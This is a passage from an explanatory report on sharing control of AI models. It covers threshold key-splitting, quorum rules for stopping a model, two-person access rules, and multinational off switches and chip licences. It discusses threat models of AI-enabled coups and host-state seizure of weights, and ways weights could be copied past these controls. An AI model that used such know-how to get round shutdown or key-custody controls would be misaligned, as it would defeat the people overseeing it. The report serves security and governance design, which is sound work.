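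A Chinese developer can't withdraw a model whose files the hospital already has. But Reiners points out that fear of an American shutdown could make European governments more dependent on models from China, which they trust less than the United States. This would be awkward for them because they have only recently come to agree with Washington about the security risks of Chinese technology.

### The European Union's rules and proposals

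Under the October 2025 version of the European Commission's purchasing criteria for cloud services, a provider receives a score from 0 to 4 under each of eight headings, and its lowest score becomes its overall level. A provider that scored 4 under seven headings and 1 for its exposure to foreign law would therefore have an overall level of 1. This rule suits a customer worried about shutdown, because storing data locally doesn't help if a foreign owner can close the account. It also makes a high overall level hard to reach, since almost every cloud, including those run by European companies, uses American processors or accelerators.

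These criteria don't bind hospitals or private companies. France goes further, generally requiring government bodies that put especially sensitive data on a commercial cloud to use a provider qualified under SecNumCloud.

In October 2026, the technology analyst Pareekh Jain told Singal that stricter legislation proposed in the EU would limit the use of American cloud companies for sensitive government data in many areas. Such a limit would protect governments from a cut-off they had failed to plan for, but it could also force them to give up better services before European companies had good replacements. For a system like the hospital's, lawmakers could instead require a tested way to keep working for, say, 90 days after losing any one supplier, and let the buyer choose how to meet it.

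The American government opposes such laws. Virtualization Review (2026) reports that the State Department told its diplomats to lobby against them, arguing that they would hinder the American AI industry. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary at the department, has publicly dismissed Europe's plans for technological sovereignty as backward and counterproductive.

### The dispute over an American kill switch

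The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 gave supporters of European independence their best example. Adshead (2026), in *Data dive*, described it as showing that the United States can use an AI "kill switch". Until then, sceptics could reasonably say that Washington had never cut Europeans off from a leading AI model.

Reiners, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, thinks the fears are overblown. He describes the order as a hasty reaction to a reported jailbreak, in which the administration used the only tool it had. If the White House wanted to coerce its allies, he argues, it could do so without ordering the country's most profitable companies to shut off their services.

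He is probably right about the motive, because an order that also left Americans without the models would be an odd way to put pressure on Europe. But a hospital whose software has stopped working faces much the same problem whatever the motive.

American companies have a strong financial reason not to cut off all of Europe, because they would lose a fortune and the customers that survived would move to competitors. They would lose almost nothing by cutting off one prosecutor or court, and the sanctions on the International Criminal Court show that the US government is willing to do it. An ordinary German hospital is unlikely to be targeted this way, but a court, a defence ministry or a company trading with a country under sanctions has more reason to pay for a locally owned or disconnected system.

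Reiners argues that the United States should guarantee Europeans access to its AI technology. He thinks this would also benefit the United States, because the fear of being cut off encourages allies to look for other suppliers. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, asked for such guarantees when he visited Washington to sign the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, but did not get them. The EU had received informal assurances that membership would not require it to copy American export controls on chips, but none about its own future access to advanced chips or models.

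A guarantee would be far cheaper than building a European copy of the American AI industry, and it could take effect much sooner. It would be most useful if it gave essential services a transition period, and let them keep using an older model when an emergency left no time for one. A general statement of friendship would be much less useful, because the government that made it could withdraw it.

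European governments can ask for a guarantee and still prepare for it to fail. The hospital could leave 90 servers in a commercial cloud and keep ten of its own, with a tested open-weight model to handle the most urgent work if the main service stopped. If an American order closed the cloud account, doctors would have a slower and somewhat older model, and the hospital would have time to find another provider.

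## Requiring several people to approve: split keys and joint authorisation

A hospital that runs its own servers with its own keys doesn't need a foreign company's permission to use them, but it may need permission from its head of IT. If one person holds the wrapping key, that person can lock everybody else out, and so can a thief who copies the key and destroys the original. Spare copies help if the key-holder falls ill, but each one could also be stolen. A threshold scheme reduces both risks by dividing the key among n custodians so that any k of them can use it together, but fewer than k cannot.

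### Shamir's scheme

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks and each scientist would carry 252 keys, whereas Shamir's method gives each scientist one number to carry.

The method relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola, while infinitely many parabolas pass through any two points. Suppose the hospital wants any three of five custodians to be able to recover a secret number, 11. To keep the numbers small, it does all the arithmetic modulo 17, using only the remainder after division by 17.

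1. The hospital picks two random numbers, say 3 and 1, and writes the polynomial q(x) = 11 + 3x + x<sup>2</sup>. The secret is q(0).
2. It gives the five custodians the values q(1) to q(5), which are 15, 4, 12, 5 and 0.
3. It destroys the polynomial and its own copy of the secret.

Custodians 1, 2 and 3 can recover the secret by calculating

3q(1) − 3q(2) + q(3) = 45 − 12 + 12 = 45

which leaves 11 after division by 17. The multipliers 3, −3 and 1 work for any parabola because they cancel the terms in x (3 − 6 + 3 = 0) and in x<sup>2</sup> (3 − 12 + 9 = 0), leaving only the constant. Other groups of three need other multipliers. For custodians 2, 3 and 4 these are 6, −8 and 3, and the sum is 24 − 96 + 15 = −57, which is again 11 modulo 17.

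If only custodians 1 and 2 conspire, they can work out that the secret is 33 + q(3). But q(3) could be any number from 0 to 16, and each value gives a different secret. All 17 secrets are equally likely, so the two have learned nothing about it, and a faster computer wouldn't help. For a real 256-bit key, the hospital would use a prime number larger than 2<sup>256</sup> in place of 17. For a threshold of six, the polynomial would go up to x<sup>5</sup>.

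The hospital can also issue new shares without changing the key, by choosing a new polynomial with the same constant. A thief who stole two shares before the change and one after it could not combine the three. Issuing new shares is useful when a custodian leaves, provided the others destroy their old ones.

Shamir also allowed some custodians to hold more shares than others. A company that requires three shares to sign a cheque could give each executive one share, each vice-president two and the president three. The president could then sign alone, so anyone judging such a scheme has to count each person's shares.

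### Using a key without reassembling it

In the cheque example, the executives insert their cards into a device that rebuilds the signing key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. The device briefly holds the whole key, so somebody who had tampered with it could keep a copy and sign later cheques without the other executives.

Threshold signatures avoid this. Each custodian signs the message with a share, and anyone can combine the partial signatures into an ordinary one. In the small example, suppose a signature is the secret, 11, multiplied by the message's digest, 6. The correct signature is 11 × 6 = 66, or 15 modulo 17. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 multiply their own shares by 6 and get 5, 7 and 4. Combining these with the same multipliers as before gives 3 × 5 − 3 × 7 + 4 = −2, which is also 15 modulo 17, and nobody has calculated the secret. With numbers this simple, anyone could find the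 secret by division. Real schemes use objects such as points on an elliptic curve, for which nobody knows a practical way to reverse the multiplication.

Decryption can work the same way. *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (2026) describes a version in which the parties generate their own shares and build the public key together, so the complete private key never exists. Each party then contributes a partial decryption. Six of nine custodians could decrypt the hospital's data key this way.

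A quorum on an HSM is simpler than threshold signatures. The HSM stores the complete key but uses it only after enough custodians have presented their smart cards or signed the request. But whoever has the device can unplug it, and its manufacturer could remove the quorum rule with a signed firmware update. With threshold signatures, the custodians can keep their shares in different buildings, on devices from different manufacturers.

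### How many can act and how many can block

When k of n custodians must approve an action, any n − k + 1 of them can block it by refusing. If six of nine must approve, for example, four can block, because only five remain. Shamir warned that giving every member a veto can paralyse a group. He suggested choosing k and n so that a large enough majority can take an action and a large enough minority can block it.

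Availability matters as much as agreement. Suppose each custodian is independently available 90 percent of the time. The chance that at least six are available is the sum of the chances for exactly nine, eight, seven and six:

0.3874 + 0.3874 + 0.1722 + 0.0446 ≈ 0.992

| Approvals needed, out of nine | Custodians who can block | Share of the time a quorum is available |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 99.9% |
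| 6 | 4 | 99.2% |
| 7 | 3 | 94.7% |
| 8 | 2 | 77.5% |
| 9 | 1 | 38.7% |

If all nine custodians had to approve, the hospital would be unable to use its key most of the time, and could lose it for good if one custodian lost a share. With a threshold of six, the key survives the loss of three shares but not four. Four custodians could therefore block its use by refusing to approve, though they could change their minds later. If they destroyed their shares, the key would be lost permanently unless somebody had a backup.

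A quorum is a poor way to approve routine work. If the hospital's main service restarted each of its 100 servers once a week and six custodians had to approve every restart, they would give 600 approvals a week between them and would soon stop reading the requests. It would be better for six of the nine custodians to approve the policy for releasing the data key, and for the key service to apply that policy automatically to each machine that passes attestation. Nobody could then change the policy alone, and servers could restart at any hour without waiting for the custodians.

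### A lower threshold for stopping

If stopping the model also requires six approvals, four custodians can keep it running against the wishes of the other five. Suppose the model starts leaving allergies out of its summaries, and each custodian independently has an even chance of thinking this serious enough to stop the model. The chance that at least six agree is 25 percent, while the chance that at least two agree is 98 percent.

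The hospital could let any one custodian stop the model, but then it would have more false alarms. If each has a 1 percent chance a year of triggering a stop wrongly, the chance of at least one false stop in a year is

1 − 0.99<sup>9</sup> ≈ 8.6%

Requiring two custodians reduces this to about 0.3 percent, even if mistakes made months apart count as a pair. If nine custodians are each available 90 percent of the time, at least two are almost always available.

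The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake could do. After a false stop, doctors read the records themselves for a few hours, so one or two custodians should be enough to order a stop. If the model controlled equipment that patients depended on, a sudden stop could hurt them, and the hospital would need a higher threshold or a simpler system to take over. Releasing the weights should require more people, because the recipient may copy them, which can make a wrong decision irreversible.

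*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting the most valuable AI models, requires two people to authorise sensitive operations. It also reproduces a caution from NIST about using this rule where an immediate response is needed for safety.

Restarting the model after a stop should take the higher number of approvals, or those who wanted it to run could turn it back on. But a custodian who can stop the model alone could then keep the hospital locked out by stopping it after every restart. The rules could let six of the other custodians suspend that custodian's power.

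The stop also needs a technical way to reach the running servers. If the model service had to collect six fresh approvals every ten minutes, it would be down for about 73 hours a year, because a quorum would be unavailable 0.83 percent of the time. It would be more practical for the key service to renew permission automatically until one or two custodians cancel it. Like the hospital's emergency accounts, the cancellation method should work even when normal sign-in has failed.

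### After the weights are decrypted

Splitting a wrapping key among custodians doesn't remove its main limit, which is that whoever controls a machine that has decrypted the weights may be able to save them. The saved copy would run without anyone's approval on any computer with enough accelerators, even if all nine custodians later withdrew their consent. Changing the key would protect only later versions of the weights.

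Thiergart and colleagues want to slow copying with hardware that caps outgoing traffic from the isolated rooms where models run. At one megabit per second, a 140-gigabyte model would take almost 13 days to copy out, and somebody might notice in that time. The cap does not stop a person who controls the room from running the model there.

### Keeping the weights divided while the model runs

The custodians would have more power if no single machine held the whole model. One way is to split the model by layers, the stages of calculation that it applies one after another. Three organisations could each run a third of the layers, passing intermediate results from one to the next. Any of them could halt the model immediately by switching off its part.

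Splitting the model between three organisations adds little computing work but some delay. If each handover takes 20 milliseconds, the three handovers needed for each word take 60, which allows about 16 words a second for one user, faster than most people read. But each organisation can read its own third of the weights, and may be able to infer something about the patients from the intermediate results. An organisation with two thirds of the weights might also train a replacement for the missing third, perhaps more cheaply than training a whole model.

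Secure multi-party computation hides the weights from the organisations as well. *SecureRouter* (2026) splits each number x into two random shares that add up to x, one for the user and one for the model provider. Neither share reveals anything by itself. To add two hidden numbers, each party just adds its own shares. Multiplying hidden numbers x and y takes more work. The parties start with shares of three prepared numbers a, b and c, where a and b are random and c = ab. They reveal only the differences e = x − a and d = y − b, which look random, and then calculate shares of

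xy = c + eb + da + ed

The model cannot run without both parties, so either can halt it. The method is slow mostly because the parties must exchange so many messages. If a model has 80 layers, each layer needs 50 exchanges, and an exchange between two cities takes 10 milliseconds, the waiting alone would take 40 seconds per word. In one building, with exchanges of 0.1 milliseconds, it would take 0.4 seconds, but then both parties would depend on the same landlord and power supply. These figures are illustrative, and better protocols need fewer exchanges. The method in *SecureRouter* also assumes that the parties may try to learn each other's private data but will follow the protocol, which is optimistic for organisations that might be in a dispute.

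If the system instead computes on encrypted data, using homomorphic encryption, the machine could keep running without the custodians, but nobody could read an answer until enough custodians helped to decrypt it. The custodians could therefore lock out the users immediately but could not shut down the machine. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) demonstrates joint decryption among three sites, all of which had to take part. In its test on lymphoma data, every coefficient of a Cox regression, a standard way of analysing survival times, matched the unencrypted calculation to within two trillionths.

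That accuracy is impressive, but a regression has a handful of coefficients, while a large language model has billions of parameters. Pattern Labs and Anthropic considered the method too immature for models of that size.

Protected hardware is by far the most practical choice. It usually reduces speed by less than 10 percent, but it remains vulnerable to physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues point out that current products also can't prevent an attacker from combining individually authorised operations to extract data.

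| Method | Who has readable weights | Who can halt a running model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quorum on the key alone | Whoever controls the machine | The machine's controller, not the custodians | Very little computing |
| Model split by layers | Each organisation has its own part | Any one organisation | Mostly network delay |
| Multi-party computation | Nobody | Any party whose share is needed | Possibly many seconds per word over long distances |
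| Homomorphic encryption with joint decryption | Nobody, if the weights are encrypted too | The machine's controller; custodians can withhold the answers | Impractical for large language models |
| Protected hardware | Only the chip, unless an attack succeeds | The machine's controller; custodians too, if the program must renew its permission | Usually under 10 percent of speed |

The hospital could sensibly combine protected hardware with a quorum over the release policy. Splitting by layers deserves more attention than it gets where the custodians are organisations with their own data centres, because it is cheap and lets each of them stop the system immediately.

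### The internet's root key

The best-known public example of joint control protects the Domain Name System, the internet's network of name servers. Computers use digital signatures to check that the servers' answers are genuine, and the chain of signatures starts with a root key. According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, the organisation that manages the root usually holds four ceremonies a year, with Trusted Community Representatives taking part. In a typical ceremony, the participants use the root key to sign the working keys for a three-month period.

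The ceremony on 30 April 2026 took place in Culpeper, Virginia. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) lists its objectives as signing the working keys for the third quarter and destroying two old HSMs. IANA broadcast it live, published audit footage and kept the following day free in case of trouble. At the previous ceremony, held in February in El Segundo, California, participants also brought in a backup HSM, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026).

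Signing early leaves time to recover from a failure. The keys signed on 30 April were for a quarter that began on 1 July, so if too few people had come, IANA would have had two months to try again. The delay also means that representatives who wanted to disrupt the internet by staying at home would have to hold out until the existing signatures expired.

Even careful people deviate from a script. A participant who had been a crypto officer for two years wrote for LACNIC, the internet registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, that the 57th ceremony was the first in that time with no exceptions to the script. Replacing a widely trusted key is also slow. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends) describes a multi-year changeover scheduled to finish in October 2026. About a month after the new key first appeared, some 90 percent of the systems that check signatures had accepted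 it.

A company's AI model would be easier to manage in one respect, since only the company's own machines need to recognise the key. But the internet's custodians have a simpler task, because they sign a small file a few times a year and nobody gains permanent control of the root by receiving one signature.

### Two-person approval at AI companies

Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to its model weights. This is one of more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. The company also limits outgoing network traffic, as the draft standard recommends.

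The two-person rule protects against one dishonest employee and against a thief with one employee's credentials. This protection weakens as more people are authorised to approve. Suppose an attacker has a 1 percent chance of compromising each authorised person, independently. With 20 people, the attacker has an 18 percent chance of compromising at least one and a 1.7 percent chance of compromising at least two. With 200 people, the chance of compromising at least two rises to 60 percent.

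The rule restricts copying and doesn't give either employee the power to shut down the model. It also doesn't protect customers from Anthropic, because both people work for the company. If Anthropic's management decided to withdraw a model, it could presumably find two employees to carry out the decision.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that a few executives or officials with exclusive control of very capable AI could use it to seize power, even in an established democracy. Earlier conspirators needed soldiers and civil servants, who could refuse to help. AI systems that replaced those people might be loyal to whoever controlled them.

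Forethought, a research organisation, therefore recommends that no small group should have sole control of such systems. Security inside an AI company should protect against even its most senior executives, and access to models without safeguards could require several people's approval. Orders to large groups of autonomous weapons should either pass through many officers or need approval from several senior officials, possibly with a court able to veto them. Forethought also recommends a remote off switch for such weapons that doesn't depend on a neural network behaving correctly.

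Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many of these protections, and that strict rules slow down ordinary work. But it argues that people often seize power because an opportunity arises, so even removable barriers could prevent most attempts. This is plausible, but less convincing because the approvers owe their jobs to the person they are supposed to restrain.

Companies' published policies fall far short of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 companies' plans for managing catastrophic risks and found it unclear who makes the final decision on major steps such as pausing development, or who can veto them. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The review covered only documents, so a company's actual practice may be better or worse.

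### RAND's security levels

Much of the discussion about protecting weights uses the five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND. Level 3 is meant to withstand criminal groups and insiders, level 4 most standard operations by leading state hackers, and level 5 most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

At level 3, even authorised staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. Level 4 adds protected hardware. At level 5, nobody has unsupervised access, and the company keeps no alternative way to recover a lost key. RAND didn't think level 5 was achievable in 2024. It recommended developing devices like HSMs that would let people use a model's weights without being able to extract them.

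The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or unworkable. The calculation for 20 and 200 people supports the first group, at least where any two people can approve a copy. RAND's restrictive software would reduce the difference, because people whose requests were approved would no longer receive the weights themselves.

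RAND's scale measures protection against theft, and a high level can make lockout more likely. If too many custodians lose their shares of a key and the company has no way to recover it, the company loses access to its encrypted weights. RAND accepts this at level 5, where it gives security strong priority over availability, but a hospital would usually put availability first.

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues builds on RAND's scale and sets out what a company would have to start building now to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. It requires at least one custodian with the company's highest clearance to take part in authorising any operation on the weights, and two authorised people to be present in the protected areas at all times. Unlike RAND's original report, the draft also covers sabotage and availability.

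*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the levels to the techniques used to build models. Such techniques are much harder to put under joint control, because an employee can pass on an idea in a short conversation without a second person's approval. RAND's main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people know the whole method.

### When nine custodians count as one

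The availability figures and any estimate of how hard the custodians are to corrupt depend on the custodians being independent. If an attacker has a 5 percent chance of compromising each of nine people separately, the chance of compromising six or more is about one in 870,000. But if all nine sign in through the same identity system, and the attacker has a 1 percent chance of taking over that system and approving requests in all nine names, the risk is at least 1 percent, nearly 9,000 times higher.

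A shared employer has a similar effect. If all nine custodians work for the hospital, its chief executive can tell them what to do and replace those who refuse. The custodians still protect the hospital from one careless engineer, but give little protection against the chief executive or a court order addressed to the hospital.

Suppose instead that three organisations appoint three custodians each, and each group follows its employer's instructions. Any two organisations can supply the six approvals required, and the third can't block them because it has only three of the four refusals needed. The six-of-nine rule therefore works as a two-of-three rule. If each organisation is unavailable 10 percent of the time, a quorum exists 97.2 percent of the time, compared with 99.2 percent for nine independent custodians with the same rate of unavailability.

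Custodians who have never met can also share a weakness if they use the same equipment. Thiergart and colleagues require encryption devices from two different suppliers on every link between sites, so that a flaw in one supplier's device doesn't expose the traffic. Custodians could likewise hold their shares on devices from different suppliers, although mixed equipment is harder to maintain. If they all rely on the same AI assistant to check requests, they might all approve the same harmful request if it is cleverly worded.

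Before relying on the number of custodians, the hospital should therefore ask who can dismiss them, who can reset their logins, who made their devices and which governments can give them orders. Anyone who could influence six of the nine custodians could use the key, and influencing four would be enough to block its use. Representatives from several parts of the world help manage the internet's root key, but both ceremony sites are in the United States, so the American government could physically reach them. Proposals to divide control of AI among several states are meant to avoid that kind of dependence on one country.

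## Proposals for states to share keys and off switches

Several proposals for governing advanced AI would distribute the key shares, or the means of switching a system off, among different states, so that no single government can reach all the custodians. Most concern AI far more powerful than the hospital's model, but some would build the controls into the same kind of chips that a hospital's servers use.

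### Intelsat for AGI

The most concrete design is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Forethought proposes that a group of mostly democratic countries together develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. They would do so through an organisation modelled on Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network.

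The project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would stop training the most capable kinds of model outside the project. The project would hire one or more companies to train those models.

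Half of the project's computers would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. Forethought worries that the United States might take full control of the data centres once AGI exists, and suggests two safeguards:

- The data centres would have off switches, and the leaders of all nine founding members would have access to them.
- If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the model's weights and distribute parts to the founding members, so that decryption would need the agreement of two thirds of them, or six.

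Forethought's *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, another copy of the proposal, suggests Shamir's scheme for the second safeguard. Splitting the weights this way would give each country a share as large as the whole model. Encrypting the weights once and splitting the 32-byte data key would be simpler.

Forethought calls the proposal a work in progress and does not plan to develop it further. The draft treaty in its appendix sets out the votes and the location of the computers, but not the off switches or the split weights. Governments that signed this draft would have no technical protection against a seizure.

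### Votes, key shares and switches

Votes in the project follow equity. The United States would have 52 percent, the other eight founders 15 percent between them, and countries that obey the project's rules 10 percent. Later investors could buy the remaining 23 percent, but companies that invested would have no votes. For the key shares, each founder counts equally, regardless of equity.

| Action | Requirement | United States alone | The other founders without it |
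|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision | More than half the votes | Can decide | Cannot decide |
| Major decision, such as releasing the weights | Two thirds of the votes and six founders | Can block, but not decide | Cannot decide |
| Decrypting the weights | Six founders | Can neither decrypt nor block | Any six can decrypt |
| Using an off switch | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

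The United States could therefore veto a release in a vote but could not stop six other founders from decrypting the weights anyway. An American government would probably object. One remedy would be to encrypt the data key twice, as Amazon's external key store does. The United States would hold one wrapping key, and any five of the other eight founders could together use the second. Decryption would still require six founders, always including the United States.

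The draft treaty has a different weakness because it could let the United States make every major decision alone. It requires two thirds of the votes for these decisions but drops the separate requirement for six founders. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and the project counted only equity with voting rights, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent.

Forethought does not specify whether one leader could use an off switch without the others, whether it would stop one data centre or all of them, or who could turn the system back on. If any one leader could stop everything, New Zealand could halt the project over an unrelated trade dispute. If six leaders had to agree, the United States would need only three allies to block a shutdown. A threshold of two or three founders would fit the purpose better, since the switches are meant to restrain one country.

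Forethought concedes that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for this". It suggests a milder version in which each founder owns some of the accelerators and can destroy only its own. If the United States owned the half on its soil, that half would keep running even if the others destroyed theirs. The threat would deter a seizure only if the United States badly needed the other half.

The other founders would have some bargaining power when the project began. They could refuse to supply chips or chip-making equipment, or could keep their researchers from working on an American project. Forethought thinks such threats would be much more believable if governments expected AGI soon. In return, the United States would share the costs, secure its chip supply and still make most decisions by itself.

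### If the host state seizes a data centre

If the American government takes over the project's data centres in the United States while the model is running, the other founders can't stop the model by withholding their key shares, because the servers have already decrypted the weights.

On ordinary servers, the government's engineers could copy the model's weights from memory to a disk. Copying a two-terabyte model would take about 27 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits per second. An off switch in the data centre would not affect the copy.

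Protected hardware would make copying harder, but physical attacks such as *TEE.fail* can defeat it, and a government that holds the building has the access those attacks require.

The result also depends on how the off switch works. A switch that needs a signal from London or Tokyo fails if the government cuts the cables first. A switch that stops the servers when a regular signal ceases would still work, but a broken cable could trigger it by accident. Allowing a day for repairs before the shutdown would also give the government a day to copy the weights. If the founders fear seizure more than accidents, they should accept a short interval, perhaps ten minutes, and some work lost to accidental shutdowns.

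If the machines stopped before anyone copied the weights, the United States would hold encrypted files and one share of the key. Six of the other founders could still decrypt their own copies and run the model in their half of the data centres. This might discourage a seizure more than the switch would, because the United States could end up as the only founder without a working model.

The United States could then train another model. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 percent. If the first model took four months to train on all the project's computers, training on the seized half would take about eight, and American companies' own data centres could shorten that considerably. The companies that built the first model might well be American too. The safeguards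 would therefore delay the United States by some months rather than stop it, though Forethought argues that even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable while AI was improving very quickly.

### A partnership without the United States

Abecassis and colleagues avoid the problem of an American host by leaving the United States out. The group, which includes several researchers at Oxford, proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries with considerable talent and computing capacity but not enough to compete alone. The partnership would minimise its use of computing that is foreign-owned or outside its members' territory. They accept that it might begin by renting computing capacity, but warn that a foreign provider could cut it off if geopolitical competition intensified.

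This protects the members much better against an American order to close their accounts, but they would still depend on American accelerators and the firmware that comes with them.

The blueprint includes no split keys or shared off switches, and lets the founding members decide who controls the models. They could license copies, run the model centrally or publish it. The choice matters because the partnership would have only a few core facilities, fewer than it has member states. If a central organisation ran the model at a site in France, the French government could lock out every other member. If each member had its own copy, no host could lock out the others, but the partnership could not stop a member that misused the model.

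### Joint approval of training runs

The proposals so far rely on control of a data centre or a key, but others would build shared control into the chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave an early account of how several parties could share the "start switch" for large training runs. Chips would begin a job only after every party had signed it cryptographically. The parties might be regulators, independent auditors or an international body. The paper cites a precedent in permissive action links, the locks that keep one person from arming a nuclear weapon alone.

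Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative and think only extreme risks might justify it. They warn that a veto would give every signatory great power over new technology and could block useful work as well as dangerous work. The signatories would need to know what they were approving, but the details of a training run are valuable secrets. A zero-knowledge proof might show, for example, that a run stayed below a size limit without revealing how the model worked, but this needs more research.

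Two years later the idea was no closer to use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a feasibility review published in April, rates 20 ways of controlling AI through hardware. It places joint approval of training runs in its lowest category, "speculative". The method has no prototype, and nobody has settled how to manage the keys, how to choose the signatories, what to do when one of them fails to respond, or how much delay the approvals would add.

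An unresponsive signatory is a hard case because either default can help an attacker. If silence counts as consent, someone who wants a run approved can cut off a likely opponent's communications. If silence counts as refusal, a country that is slow, in political crisis or under cyberattack blocks everybody. Requiring only six of nine signatures would help, and so would asking for them weeks in advance, as the internet's root-key custodians do. Training runs take months to plan, so some delay at the start should be tolerable.

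Restarts would be a bigger problem. If hardware faults interrupted a three-month run twice a day, the project would need about 180 restarts. The signatories could hardly approve each one, so their signatures would have to cover the whole run. The chips would then have to verify that a restarted job was the one the signatories had approved.

Joint approval also controls only the start of training. A signatory that changed its mind partway through could not stop the run, and would have no control over the finished model unless a separate rule covered how the model is used.

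### One cycle of a chip licence

Expiring licences can halt chips that are already running. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares such a licence to a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computing. Once the chip has used that amount, it stops or slows down until its operator obtains another licence.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a version that works through firmware. For a chip that runs at 1.5 billion clock cycles a second and has a 30-day allowance, one cycle of the licence would go like this:

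1. The regulator writes a licence that allows the chip about 3.9 quadrillion clock cycles (1.5 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 86,400 × 30) and signs it with a private key.
2. The operator stores the licence in the chip's permanent memory. It could arrive on a memory stick, so the chip needs no internet connection.
3. When the chip starts, it checks the signature on its own firmware. The firmware then looks for an unused licence, checks its signature with the regulator's public key and makes sure that the allowance is reasonable, not a negative number for instance.
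4. The firmware adds the allowance to a meter, and subtracts clock cycles while the chip works.
5. When the allowance runs out, the firmware looks for another licence. If there is none, the chip stops or slows. In a RAND design that Ansari describes, it falls to 1 percent of its normal performance.

The regulator never has to send a stop command, so the operator can't avoid a shutdown by cutting the connection. But the method is slow, because a 30-day allowance would last 60 days on a chip that works half the time. Ideally, the design also lets a chip store several licences to avoid needless interruptions. A chip with three unused 30-day licences could run for 90 days after the regulator refused to issue more.

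If the hospital's accelerators worked this way, all 100 servers would eventually stop without new licences, even if the hospital owned the building, held the wrapping key and controlled every administrator account.

### Who signs the firmware

Whoever signs the firmware that checks the licences can issue a version that skips the check or accepts another regulator's licences. If nine states shared the licence key but NVIDIA alone signed the firmware, NVIDIA could undo the arrangement with one update, and the American government might order it to.

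*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) would also divide the power to update the chip's firmware. The chip would hold a list of authorised signers and a threshold, k, and would install an update only if at least k of those signers had signed it. The licences could specify a minimum firmware version, so an operator that refused an update would eventually be unable to use the chip.

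An update can also change the list of signers or the threshold, which is the number of signatures required. If the threshold is six out of nine, six states could sign an update that removes the other three. Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different kinds of update. Changes to the list of signers should presumably have the highest.

This signing procedure is part of a larger proposal called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. A small "guarantee processor" would monitor the accelerator and could stop work that broke the agreed rules. A sealed enclosure around both would either show signs of tampering or permanently disable the accelerator if someone broke in. States could use the system to prevent forbidden work, or only to prove to one another what their chips had done.

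### Vetoes and hostage-taking

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider how states might share control of the rules that govern AI chips. In their basic version, a few major states or blocs must all sign any change, and each set of rules expires after, say, three months. If no new set has been signed by then, the chips lock down. Requiring unanimity keeps one group of states from writing rules against another, but it also lets any signatory threaten to shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign the next set.

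To prevent this, a majority could extend the existing rules without agreeing on new ones. That works less well with few members. With three blocs, two can refuse an extension and make demands of the third. If a single signature can extend the rules, a state could agree to stricter ones in public while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's signing key in a device that numbers every signature in sequence, so that it could not produce two conflicting versions, but they leave the details to further research.

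Another option is to make a licence valid if any one of several major states signs it. The hospital's chips would then stop only if all those states refused to sign. This gives the best protection against a politically motivated lockout, but any one state could keep a dangerous system running.

Some computing could also stay outside the signers' control. Aarne and Petrie describe a baseline set of rules that would always permit small jobs, and perhaps the use of models that the authorities had once approved as safe. A hospital could then keep summarising records during any dispute between governments. They expect this baseline to be very difficult to build into early versions. They add that nobody could repair a security flaw in a permanent baseline without the users' cooperation.

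The most dangerous case is a state that has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips. If it then refused to sign anything further, its rivals' chips would lock down while its own kept working. Partly for this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement in which chips only report what they do would probably be more stable than one in which they enforce rules. Under such an agreement, a state that caught another cheating could respond immediately with its own unrestricted chips. This is a serious argument against rivals sharing off switches, but a weaker one against allies doing so for protection against their host.

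### Locked weights

Model locking controls the finished model instead of the computing. Chips would encrypt the weights during training, and the model would run only on authorised chips until an outside body released a decryption key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this body could be a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a group of safety evaluators. Several parties could also share the key, as the founders would in Forethought's plan.

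Locking would make stolen weights useless on ordinary machines. It would not prevent misuse by the laboratory that trained the model, or by a government that seized the laboratory, because both would have authorised chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore recommend combining locking with limits on computing.

The table shows the state of these proposals. The estimates of research time come from Al Ramiah and colleagues, and the rating of joint approval comes from Ansari.

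| Proposal | What it could stop | What it could not stop | Readiness |
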